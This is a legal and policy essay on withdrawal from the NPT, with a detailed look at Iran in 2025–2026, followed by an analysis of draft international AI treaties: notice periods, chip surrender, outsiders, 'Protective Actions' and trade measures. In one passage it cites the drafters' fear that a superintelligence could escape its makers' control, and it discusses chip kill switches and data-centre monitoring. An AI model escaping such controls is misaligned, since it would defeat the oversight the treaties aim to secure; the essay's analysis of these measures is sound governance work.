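Article 103 matters less here than in the Lockerbie case. It deals with conflicting obligations, and the NPT does not oblige anyone to withdraw, so a state ordered not to leave can comply with both the order and the treaty by staying. Libya's claimed right corresponded to something Britain owed it, whereas the right to leave the NPT requires only that the other parties accept the departure. The order would bind through Article 25 alone. Article 103 would matter more for third countries, such as one with a treaty duty to deliver reactor fuel that the Council had told it to withhold.

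The harder case is a state that ignores the order and lets its three months' notice expire. One view is that the withdrawal has no effect because the Charter forbade it. The other is that the state has left the NPT and broken the Charter by doing so. The second view fits the texts better, since Article X has no exception for Council orders and Article 103 does not cancel the act of withdrawal. The other parties would then lose their claims under the treaty, and only the Council's order would still bind the state.

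The Council can avoid the question by giving orders about a state's conduct instead of its treaty membership, as it did with North Korea in resolution 1718. The order would again have to include the terms of the state's safeguards agreement, because that agreement lapses when the state withdraws from the treaty.

An order to delay would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. Under Article 40, the Council could order a state to hold its notice of withdrawal for six months while inspectors checked its declarations. Provisional measures under that article do not prejudice the rights of the states concerned, so the right to withdraw would remain intact. A delay would also meet the objection of lawyers who think Chapter VII covers only temporary measures. The resolution would still need nine votes and no veto.

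### What the Council promised in 2009

On 24 September 2009 Barack Obama chaired a summit of the Security Council, which unanimously adopted resolution 1887. In the resolution, the Council "undertakes to address without delay" any notice of withdrawal from the NPT, including the events that the departing state describes, and affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left.

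The Council turned two of the earlier proposals into advice for exporters. It "encourages" them to reserve a right to take back nuclear goods if the buyer withdraws from its safeguards agreement or the IAEA finds the buyer in breach of it. It "urges" them to require that safeguards on supplied goods continue if the agreement ends.

None of this requires a departing state to do anything. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and it used "decides" only to keep the subject on its agenda. Its promise about withdrawal notices commits it at most to a discussion, which could be a single meeting. When there is a violation, the resolution has the Council determine whether there is a threat to the peace, and Goldschmidt had hoped to avoid that kind of case-by-case vote. The 2010 review conference recorded that states disagreed about how the right to withdraw relates to other international law.

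### War and the withdrawal bills

Iranian negotiators sometimes hinted at leaving the NPT during talks with the Europeans before 2005, as Bunn and Rhinelander note. In 2012 a former deputy foreign minister, Sadegh Kharrazi, wrote that Iran would have to reconsider its membership if the West kept denying its right to enrich uranium. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 made the threat more serious.

After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran complained that the agency had not condemned the attacks and said it feared for the safety of its sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The law restricted inspections but did not end Iran's membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

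A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, elected his son Mojtaba Khamenei (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026). Attacks again hit nuclear facilities.

On 28 March Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, introduced a bill to withdraw from the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal, and make new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). Iranian media said the bill would go through "with triple urgency". But parliament had not met in person since the war began, and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could veto the bill even if parliament passed it.

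The bill was still pending in the autumn. On 20 September *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported that lawmakers had put a withdrawal bill before the board that runs parliament's business. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, later said in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* that withdrawal was a decision for the state's leadership. Once the leaders decided, he said, parliament would quickly supply "legal cover". His account suggests that the bills serve as a signal and as preparation, and that readers will be able to infer little about parliament's own wishes from the date of a vote.

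### The review conference of 2026

The NPT's eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, a month after Shariati introduced his bill. The United States and Iran clashed over Iran's nuclear programme and Iran's selection as one of the conference's many vice-presidents. Iran had submitted five working papers after the war broke out, which Flatoff reads as a sign that it meant to take part.

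At the conference, North Korea's ambassador repeated that his country was not bound by the treaty. Iran took part as a party, while its parliament was considering a bill to leave. A review conference can record how the parties interpret Article X but cannot remove the right to withdraw, so even an agreed text on withdrawal would not have stopped Iran from giving notice.

### The referral of September 2026

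On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (*IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). Britain, France, Germany and the United States had proposed the resolution, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that any "non-compliance" was a result of the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, which is only partly true. The Board made the non-compliance finding behind the referral on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing. It did so because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran has since refused to admit inspectors to the bombed sites or account for its enriched uranium, and that refusal does follow from the attacks.

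Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft in the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. The draft received eleven votes in favour, with two abstentions, according to Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

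The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly on 1 October that Washington would seek an independent multinational panel to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The panel would resemble the team that eleven governments set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea. It would face an added difficulty, because Russia and China accept that the North Korean sanctions exist but deny that the Iranian ones do.

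The Council met on the referral on 27 October. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting, and Russia disputed its legality, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). Adopting an agenda is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. Eleven members voted for the agenda, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council had divided the same way before a meeting on Iran on 9 June, as the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* records. At that meeting Liberia's delegate complained that the Council had "allowed competing legal interpretations to displace collective responsibility".

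In October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, asked Iran for access and information on its declared material, including the highly enriched uranium. He told the Council that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Since the referral the Council has debated Iran and voted on monitoring but has given Iran no new order. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, had called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

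The October meeting also indicates that if Iran gave notice to leave, Western governments would have the nine votes to put the notice on the agenda, so the Council could keep its 2009 promise. But Russia and China would block any order.

### The Assembly's call and the government's answer

On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts called on officials to examine withdrawal from the NPT, revise the country's defence doctrine and build the necessary deterrent. It described these steps as "unavoidable necessities" in a statement quoted in Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. The Assembly argued that threats against Iran's nuclear facilities showed the country could not rely on international institutions.

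One of the threats came on 31 October, when President Donald Trump said that one or two targets remained to be dealt with, including an underground nuclear site, according to Xinhua's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026). The Assembly's support matters because the demand to withdraw had come mostly from parliament until then. But it asked officials to "examine" withdrawal under the leader's guidance, which leaves the decision with him.

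Iran's leaders disagree on nuclear policy. President Masoud Pezeshkian and former president Hassan Rouhani still support a purely peaceful programme, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Insider's *Совет экспертов Ирана заявил о рассмотрении выхода из Договора о нераспространении*. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said that Iran may leave the treaty if military attacks resume, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

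On 23 November Baghaei told reporters that nobody had notified the foreign ministry of a decision to withdraw. He said that Iran was still a party "for the time being" and was fulfilling its obligations, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). The claim that Iran was fulfilling its obligations is hard to reconcile with the Board's findings.

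In TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*, the Iranian lawmaker Abolfazl Zohrevand argues that the strikes and the killing of nuclear scientists have already "pushed" Iran out of the treaty, so it need not announce anything. His argument fails even on Joyner's generous reading of Article X, because an attack by other states cannot end a party's membership, and the right to withdraw depends on a decision that Iran has not made.

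### Iran's extraordinary events

Iran has not given notice of withdrawal, so it has not formally stated any extraordinary events, but its officials have already made the argument they would probably use. In October Baghaei said that Iran had been a party since 1970, had kept its obligations, and had then suffered military attack and the assassination of its scientists, according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). Iran has also told the Security Council that the strikes on safeguarded facilities violated the Charter's ban on the use of force, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

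These reasons fit Article X much better than North Korea's did. The events concern nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, so they relate to the treaty's subject. One of the attackers is a nuclear-weapon state and a party to the treaty. A war that killed the country's leader affects its supreme interests. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, objected that the dangers North Korea cited had existed before it joined, so nothing extraordinary had happened. That objection does not apply to Iran, because the strikes came after it joined.

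In 2012, Joyner thought Iran's reasons for withdrawing were at least as convincing as the American reasons for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Iran's grievances then were sanctions, cyberattacks, the killing of scientists and denial of peaceful technology. Its case has become considerably stronger since.

The Board's finding of non-compliance in June 2025, made before the first strike, weakens Iran's claim that it was wronged while keeping every rule. But the finding does not make the attacks less extraordinary, and Article X does not require a withdrawing state to have complied with the treaty. If Iran gave proper notice, its withdrawal would very probably take effect after three months.

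Joyner wrote that leaving the treaty would remove the main legal basis for calling Iran's programme unlawful and put Iran on the same footing as India, Pakistan and Israel. That overstated the benefit in 2012, because Council resolutions then required Iran to suspend enrichment whether or not it belonged to the treaty. Whether the claim would be true now depends on the dispute over snapback. On the E3's reading, Iran would still have to suspend enrichment after withdrawing. If Russia and China are right that the old resolutions have ended, withdrawal would free Iran from its main duties on enrichment and inspection.

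### Why a state may prefer to stay and limit access

In practice, Iran already has much of what withdrawal would give it. Inspectors cannot enter the enrichment plants or check the stockpile, although the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the most highly enriched uranium remains at one site. According to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Iran's official position is that it keeps its commitments but cannot carry out every procedure as it would in normal times.

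Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, a state can plead impossibility only if an object it needs to perform the treaty has been lost or destroyed, and a temporary obstacle only suspends the duty. Rubble and unexploded bombs might justify a delay in letting inspectors into a damaged plant. They do not explain why Iran has not provided updated records of its uranium, or why, as Grossi told the Council, it has not granted the access he requested at undamaged sites other than Bushehr.

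Leaving the treaty would also put Iran's civilian nuclear programme and Russian support at risk. In Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*, Baghaei gave the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason for membership. Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, and under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules it should not sell fuel to a state without full safeguards. Bushehr was the only plant where Iran was admitting inspectors in October, and it is also the one most dependent on a foreign supplier. The Kremlin does not want Iran to leave the treaty, Kommersant reports, and Iran needs Russia's veto in the Security Council.

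A notice of withdrawal would also give Iran's enemies three months' warning and a public sign that it might build a bomb. The United States and Israel have attacked twice without such a notice, so membership has given Iran little protection. But leaving could lead governments that opposed the earlier attacks to support another one.

The threat to leave is useful to Iran only until Iran carries it out. Rezaei uses it as a deterrent by tying withdrawal to new attacks. Pezeshkian similarly uses inspections as a bargaining tool. He told Fox News in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, although its safeguards agreement already requires inspections. North Korea did much the same between 1993 and 2002, when it kept its withdrawal suspended and received fuel oil in exchange for freezing plutonium production.

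This account of Iran's interests is inferred from its conduct, since its officials cite safety and the attacks as their reasons. Those interests could change quickly. If a strike destroyed the Bushehr plant or Russia stopped protecting Iran at the Security Council, staying in the treaty would be worth less. Staying also has disadvantages, because the IAEA can keep reporting breaches and other governments can use those reports to justify their own sanctions.

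Most of the proposals made after North Korea's withdrawal would do nothing about this situation, because they take effect only when a state gives notice or leaves. Germany's proposed bar on withdrawal would keep Iran in the treaty, which it has not left. Goldschmidt's companion resolution is the exception, because a finding of non-compliance like that of June 2025 would have triggered it. It would have given inspectors a wider legal right of access, but Iran could have refused them on the same safety grounds it gives now.

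## How draft AI treaties deal with states that stay out or leave, 2023–2026

The NPT's parties began arguing about the consequences of withdrawal only after North Korea had left, when any new limit on withdrawal needed the consent of the states it would restrain. No treaty limiting AI development exists yet, so drafters can still include terms for non-members and departing members in the original text. Researchers have published drafts since 2023. The drafts have no official standing, but the researchers knew the nuclear record and could choose which parts of it to copy.

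*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic, to develop. Drafters count these steps because they can measure them, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it.

Two years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants AI development halted, wrote a much longer text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same limit and adds inspectors, a register of AI chips and a ban on some research. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would form an Executive Council in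 which each has a veto, and any amendment they agreed on would bind every other party.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap and asks how such an agreement should end.

### Notice periods

| Agreement | Notice before leaving | Who receives the notice | Must the state explain its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | The depositary governments | No |
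| NPT (1968) | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | All other parties, the OPCW's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, longer if the state is then at war | The depositary | Yes |
| Miotti's draft (2023) | Six months | The UN secretary-general, as depositary | Yes |
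| Scher and colleagues' draft (2025) | Twelve months | The coalition's technical body | Not expressly |
| Finke's recommendation (2026) | Four months | Not specified | Not specified |

The survey of older treaties in Finke's appendix gives the NPT's period as six months, but Article X sets three.

All three AI proposals reuse the NPT's test of extraordinary events, and the two full drafts copy its wording, so a state can leave if it "decides" that such events have happened. As under the NPT, the departing state is the first judge of its own reasons. Finke rates this kind of clause low on accuracy, meaning that a departure is little indication of whether the risk has fallen, and low on verifiability. Finke recommends the clause largely on the assumption that a state outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

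Miotti's treaty would come into force sixty days after the second ratification, so it could operate with almost every country outside it, but it has no clause about those countries. Parties may not transfer an AI system above the limit to anyone, but they may sell chips to anyone. They must report suspected work on highly dangerous systems to the Security Council, but the clause refers to an "individual or group", not a state, and Article 35 of the UN Charter already lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council. A party that leaves keeps its chips and models and, unlike a state leaving the NPT, does not have to notify the Council.

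### Why four months

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined, and that some states outside the treaty have a smaller but real capacity to build advanced AI. If one of these states obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre for them, the parties would want to be free of the limit by the time the centre opened. Their notice period should therefore be no longer than the construction time. In April 2026, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, was twelve months. The fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, and the recommendation is based on that figure.

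A longer notice period is hard to justify if the outsider really can build its centre in four months. Under the 2025 draft, which requires twelve months' notice, a party that gave notice on the day construction began would still be bound for eight months after the centre opened.

The calculation depends on the parties noticing the construction at once. A government that found out two months late would need a notice period of two months. The calculation also assumes that the parties cannot stop the outsider from getting chips or predict when it will, and that construction does not speed up. Finke acknowledges both of these assumptions. If construction did get faster, the same reasoning would shorten the notice period towards zero, so construction time seems a poor basis for a figure that the parties would have to fix for years.

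Finke also compares four months with the notice periods in 86 international agreements studied by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau in 2010. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require longer notice. States have often accepted a period this short, though that does not mean four months would suit an AI treaty.

A notice period also gives the remaining states time to negotiate, inspect or prepare. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months with those states in mind. The Security Council did not use the three months it had in 2003, so four months would probably have changed little. Twelve months is unlikely to have done more unless the departing state had duties during the notice period.

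If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. The example is a poor fit because that treaty let any party end it for all with two years' notice, as Japan did in 1934. Without a clause, a party that wanted to leave would probably argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this argument would most likely rest on an outsider having a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But the Vienna Convention accepts the argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, and parties that negotiated a treaty partly from fear of outsiders would almost certainly have foreseen this one.

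Under the same paper's proposal, the whole agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A reluctant party might then wait for the term to end, which would do it less diplomatic harm than withdrawing.

### Giving up the chips before leaving

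Article XV of the 2025 draft sets duties for a state during its twelve-month notice period. The state must cooperate with the coalition until the other members can certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send every chip cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, and equipment such as machines for making advanced chips, to places that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

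Scher and colleagues found no withdrawal clause in earlier treaties that goes so far. The clause resembles the proposals that France and others made for the NPT after 2003, but improves on them by covering everything the state holds, including chips it made itself, and by having the state accept the duty when it joins. The duty is legally sound because it applies while the state is still a party, so it needs neither an amendment nor a Security Council order.

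A departing state might not comply, because a government that believes its supreme interests are in danger would have to disarm before it could act on that belief. The draft also does not make certification a condition of leaving. On the reasoning that Daniel Joyner applied to the NPT's notice requirements, a state that kept its chips and let the twelve months expire would have broken the treaty but would still have left it. Drafters could close this gap by adding that no withdrawal takes effect until the coalition has certified it.

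The clause is weakest against the two states that matter most. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any decision about the destination of its own chips, and no one else could take the chips away. The paper mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The two governments could install switches in each other's data centres that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or the parties could put the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. With such measures, a departing state could lose the use of its chips whether or not it accepted that it had a duty. None of them exists in a form that governments could rely on, and the paper cites an estimate of two to five years to develop secure on-chip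 controls.

The draft also includes earlier measures to limit the damage from a withdrawal. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, need the Executive Council's consent, which depends partly on the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. The concern is that a state could join, build a chip industry with foreign equipment and then leave, much as a state can acquire nuclear technology inside the NPT and then withdraw. The Council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips so that no party can build up a stockpile before leaving.

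### What the 2025 draft asks of outsiders

Article I of the draft provides that only parties may own or operate the AI chips and factories that could lead to ASI without supervision. Under the third-party rule this cannot bind a state outside the treaty, so it works only through the parties, which must refuse to supply such a state. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to an outsider. The coalition must also authorise and track sales of other chips made with processes at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which include many of the chips in phones, cars and ordinary computers. Unless finished products are exempt, the clause could give the coalition control over much of an outsider's electronics trade.

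Outsiders could still rent computing power in the parties' data centres, which inspectors would monitor. A company from a non-party state would come under the treaty's rules when it used chips in a party's territory, even if its own government had refused to sign. Under the proposal, the parties could also withdraw this remote access.

Article X encourages parties to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI activity in countries outside the treaty but does not oblige them to. It also requires parties to offer asylum to people who report violations, which might draw informants out of a holdout state. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, are less useful in such a state. The "nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours, but a state outside the treaty has not agreed to this, and the inspection team needs the approval of the party it is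 inspecting.

Under the 2025 draft treaty, a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The authors say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, however, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within twelve hours, so no party can block one alone.

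### Protective Actions

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, Article XII lets any party take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging AI development with cyber operations, seizing chips, and taking military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The target may be a party, a state that never joined, a state that has left or a private group. The acting party needs credible evidence that the target is working towards ASI, or imminently intends to, in breach of the agreement. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and not a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The party must publish its reasons and stop when the danger has gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions in response, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

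Article II makes the evidence requirement easier to meet by presuming that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is aimed at ASI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the limit of 10²⁴ operations to train. A state outside the treaty that repeated that training run would meet the draft's test for military action, even though anyone can already download the finished model. Force would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

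Scher and colleagues argue that governments which understood the danger would act against a rogue project whatever a treaty said. In their view, an explicit clause strengthens deterrence and lets drafters add limits, such as the ban on occupation, that would otherwise be missing. The argument has some force, but the limits depend on the Executive Council's review. The Council decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China would have to accept a finding against itself.

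### The legal basis for force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members from using force against any state, except with Security Council authorisation under Chapter VII or in self-defence under Article 51. The parties to an AI treaty can give up their own claims against one another, so the promise not to retaliate would be valid between them, but they cannot give up the claims of a state that never joined. If the treaty appeared to permit an attack on such a state, the attacker's Charter duty not to use force would take priority under Article 103. The target would keep its right to defend itself, and allies outside the treaty could help it.

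A state that joined and then left is in a somewhat different position, because it agreed in Article XV to remain open to Protective Actions. The claim against such a state is arguable, though weak. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty impose duties that continue after withdrawal. Governments may also consent to foreign forces on their territory, and members of the African Union agreed in its founding treaty that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. But the Union's assembly makes that decision, whereas Article XII lets any single party decide. Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can set aside, and a state that resists an attack has plainly withdrawn its consent.

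The draft relies mainly on self-defence, on the grounds that ASI anywhere would threaten every state and that the danger would come too fast for a government to wait, so self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Under Article 51 the right arises "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The panel that advised the UN secretary-general in 2004 agreed, but concluded that a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council. The draft applies the word "imminently" to the start of the forbidden AI work. A state that intended to begin a training run next month could still be years from having anything that could hurt anyone.

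It is also hard to see who the attacker would be. The authors mainly fear that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, which would be an accident and not an attack by the state hosting it. A government that runs an unsafe nuclear reactor endangers its neighbours, but nobody thinks this gives them a right to bomb the reactor in self-defence. The authors could answer that no accident has ever threatened everyone alive, and that the drafters of the UN Charter did not imagine one, but that is a reason to change the law or go to the Security Council. The authors also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify their agreement, but Article 51 has no test based on probability.

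The precedents cited for Protective Actions do not settle whether such actions would be lawful against a state outside the treaty. Some are acts of the Security Council, including the sanctions on Iran and the inspections in Iraq after 1991. Others are acts of individual governments whose legality many states dispute, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The list leaves out the closest case, Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Israel claimed self-defence against a weapon that did not yet exist, and the Council condemned the strike.

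To support the claim that a state remains exposed after it withdraws, the authors cite resolution 1718 on North Korea. But the Security Council issued that order under the Charter and did not authorise force. The resolution does not support the idea that a treaty's remaining parties can impose duties on a state that has left, still less that one of them may attack it.

The clause could also make the treaty easier to challenge. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as a reason to join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a government that signed to avoid being bombed could later claim that it had never validly joined. Syria could have made a similar argument in 2013 but did not, though a state that wanted to leave an AI treaty might.

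### Trade measures under the Montreal Protocol

Parties to a treaty can restrict their trade with non-parties without those states' consent. The most successful measure of this kind is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The negotiators feared that producers would move to countries that had not joined, leaving the parties to bear the cost while the damage continued.

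Article 4 restricts trade in stages. From 1990 parties could not import the listed chemicals from outsiders, and from 1993, after an amendment, they could not export them to outsiders. In 1991 the parties agreed on a list of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, and then had to stop importing those from outsiders. They also had to consider banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because a cleaned circuit board carries no trace of the solvent for an inspector to detect.

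Two further rules made the measures fairer and more durable. The first let an outsider trade as if it were a party if it showed that it was obeying the controls. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, followed the controls voluntarily. Under the second, a party that refuses a later amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals the amendment covers. The amendment still cannot bind that party without its consent, but the party can face the trade measures on those chemicals.

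Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and its 198 parties also include the European Union and a few states outside the UN. No party has ever withdrawn. If one did, it would become an outsider under Article 4 and lose the trade when its one year's notice ended, so the protocol treats leaving the same as staying out.

The trade measures partly explain this record. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in February 1992, after the parties had agreed which products to ban from import but before the ban began. But China and India joined only after the parties had created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. The chemical industry had found affordable replacements, and no government thought that CFCs would give it power over its rivals.

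The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar measure, which has had less success. Since 2000, it has barred parties from trading one class of weapons ingredients with non-parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have still not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. The banned trade was probably too small to influence governments that had security reasons for staying out.

### Certifying jurisdictions

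Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of trade measures to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would create an International AI Organization to check whether each country's regulators enforce minimum safety standards. It would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators, so that leading AI states would not have to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors.

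Participating states would then pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell such a country specialised chips. A country could lose its own certificate for failing to adopt these trade laws. This addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government usually hopes others will bear the cost of enforcing them, as China and Russia did with North Korea's oil. A government that kept trading with an outsider would risk its own access to the market, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

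The proposal is modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and banking. The closest parallel for dealing with states that stay out is the Financial Action Task Force, which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It assesses countries whether or not they are members and publishes a list of those with weak controls, whose banks then find it harder to do business abroad. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories, many of them small financial centres, and by October 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws. Iran and North Korea have stayed on its later lists for years. The method works on countries that need foreign banks, but it works much less well on governments that have already accepted isolation.

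Trade law limits the scheme, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally discriminate between one another's goods. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the way it applied the ban, which in effect required other countries to copy American rules. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed for different methods of protection. A scheme that certifies conduct, like the one Trager and colleagues propose, therefore has a better chance under WTO law than one that punishes non-membership. The 2025 draft denies chips to non-members, with no general exception for those that keep the rules, so its parties would probably have to rely on the WTO's exception for national security.

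The import ban would be hard to enforce on goods made with uncertified AI, and the Montreal parties faced a similar problem in 1993. A machine part designed with an uncertified AI system looks like any other part. Customs officers could block an AI service sold from an uncertified country much more easily than they could trace its use in a factory, so the ban would work mainly against companies that sell AI itself.

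The scheme also covers only civilian AI and excludes systems a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The stated reasons are that private companies lead the field and that arms control takes longer. A holdout government could therefore keep its certificate while its army pursued the most dangerous work. Resolution 1540 left a similar gap for governments' own weapons programmes.

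### Chip supply as leverage

Denying chips to outsiders looks more promising than denying them a market, because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Most AI chips come from a process that only two or three plants can run. A handful of governments could therefore stop nearly all sales to an outsider. Uranium suppliers could never do this to India, because it had its own ore.

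Chips also become outdated in a few years, so a state outside the treaty would have to keep buying new ones. Chipmaking equipment is the more important export to control, because a factory can keep producing chips for much longer than that. The arrangement depends on Taiwan, which probably could not join the treaty as a state. The proposal is for Taiwan to declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

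Smuggling makes it harder to deny chips to a holdout. The paper estimates that sixteen H100 chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, about 130 chips, costing some $4 million, would reach it in ninety days. The paper says that investigators could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at the same price. Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that American controls have to cover dozens of countries to prevent smuggling and misuse, because current enforcement methods leave little alternative. A coalition that denied chips to one holdout would likewise have to watch every country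 through which the holdout might buy them.

A small smuggled cluster is still far from the frontier. A training run a hundred times larger, at 10²⁶ operations, would take about 13,000 of the same chips for ninety days, which a holdout would struggle to smuggle or hide. But the paper also cites an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. After three years at that rate, fewer than 500 chips could do the work of the 13,000. The draft's response is its ban on research, but the ban does not bind states outside the treaty, and researchers there could publish their methods for anyone to use.

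Chips made outside the coalition's control are a bigger problem, and they are made mainly in China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already produces some notable AI chips. If China joined, its factories would be inspected and the coalition would control almost the entire supply. If it stayed out, it could equip itself and sell to other holdouts. Chip denial is therefore strong against every holdout except China, whose absence would damage the treaty most.

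An outsider needs to buy less if it can start from an open model, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, many of them open. The draft accepts that no one can stop people using these models, and would instead ban training them further with more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored even inside the coalition, could pass the 10²³ limit in about 73 days. An outsider with the same sixteen chips could download a powerful model for free and would have no duty to stop training it at that limit.

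The controls also last only as long as the suppliers want to keep them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition on India lasted until the United States, its largest member, preferred to trade. On 8 December 2025, the day of the smuggling announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a more capable successor to the H100, to approved customers in China.

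## Whether the Council could bind states that refuse an AI regime

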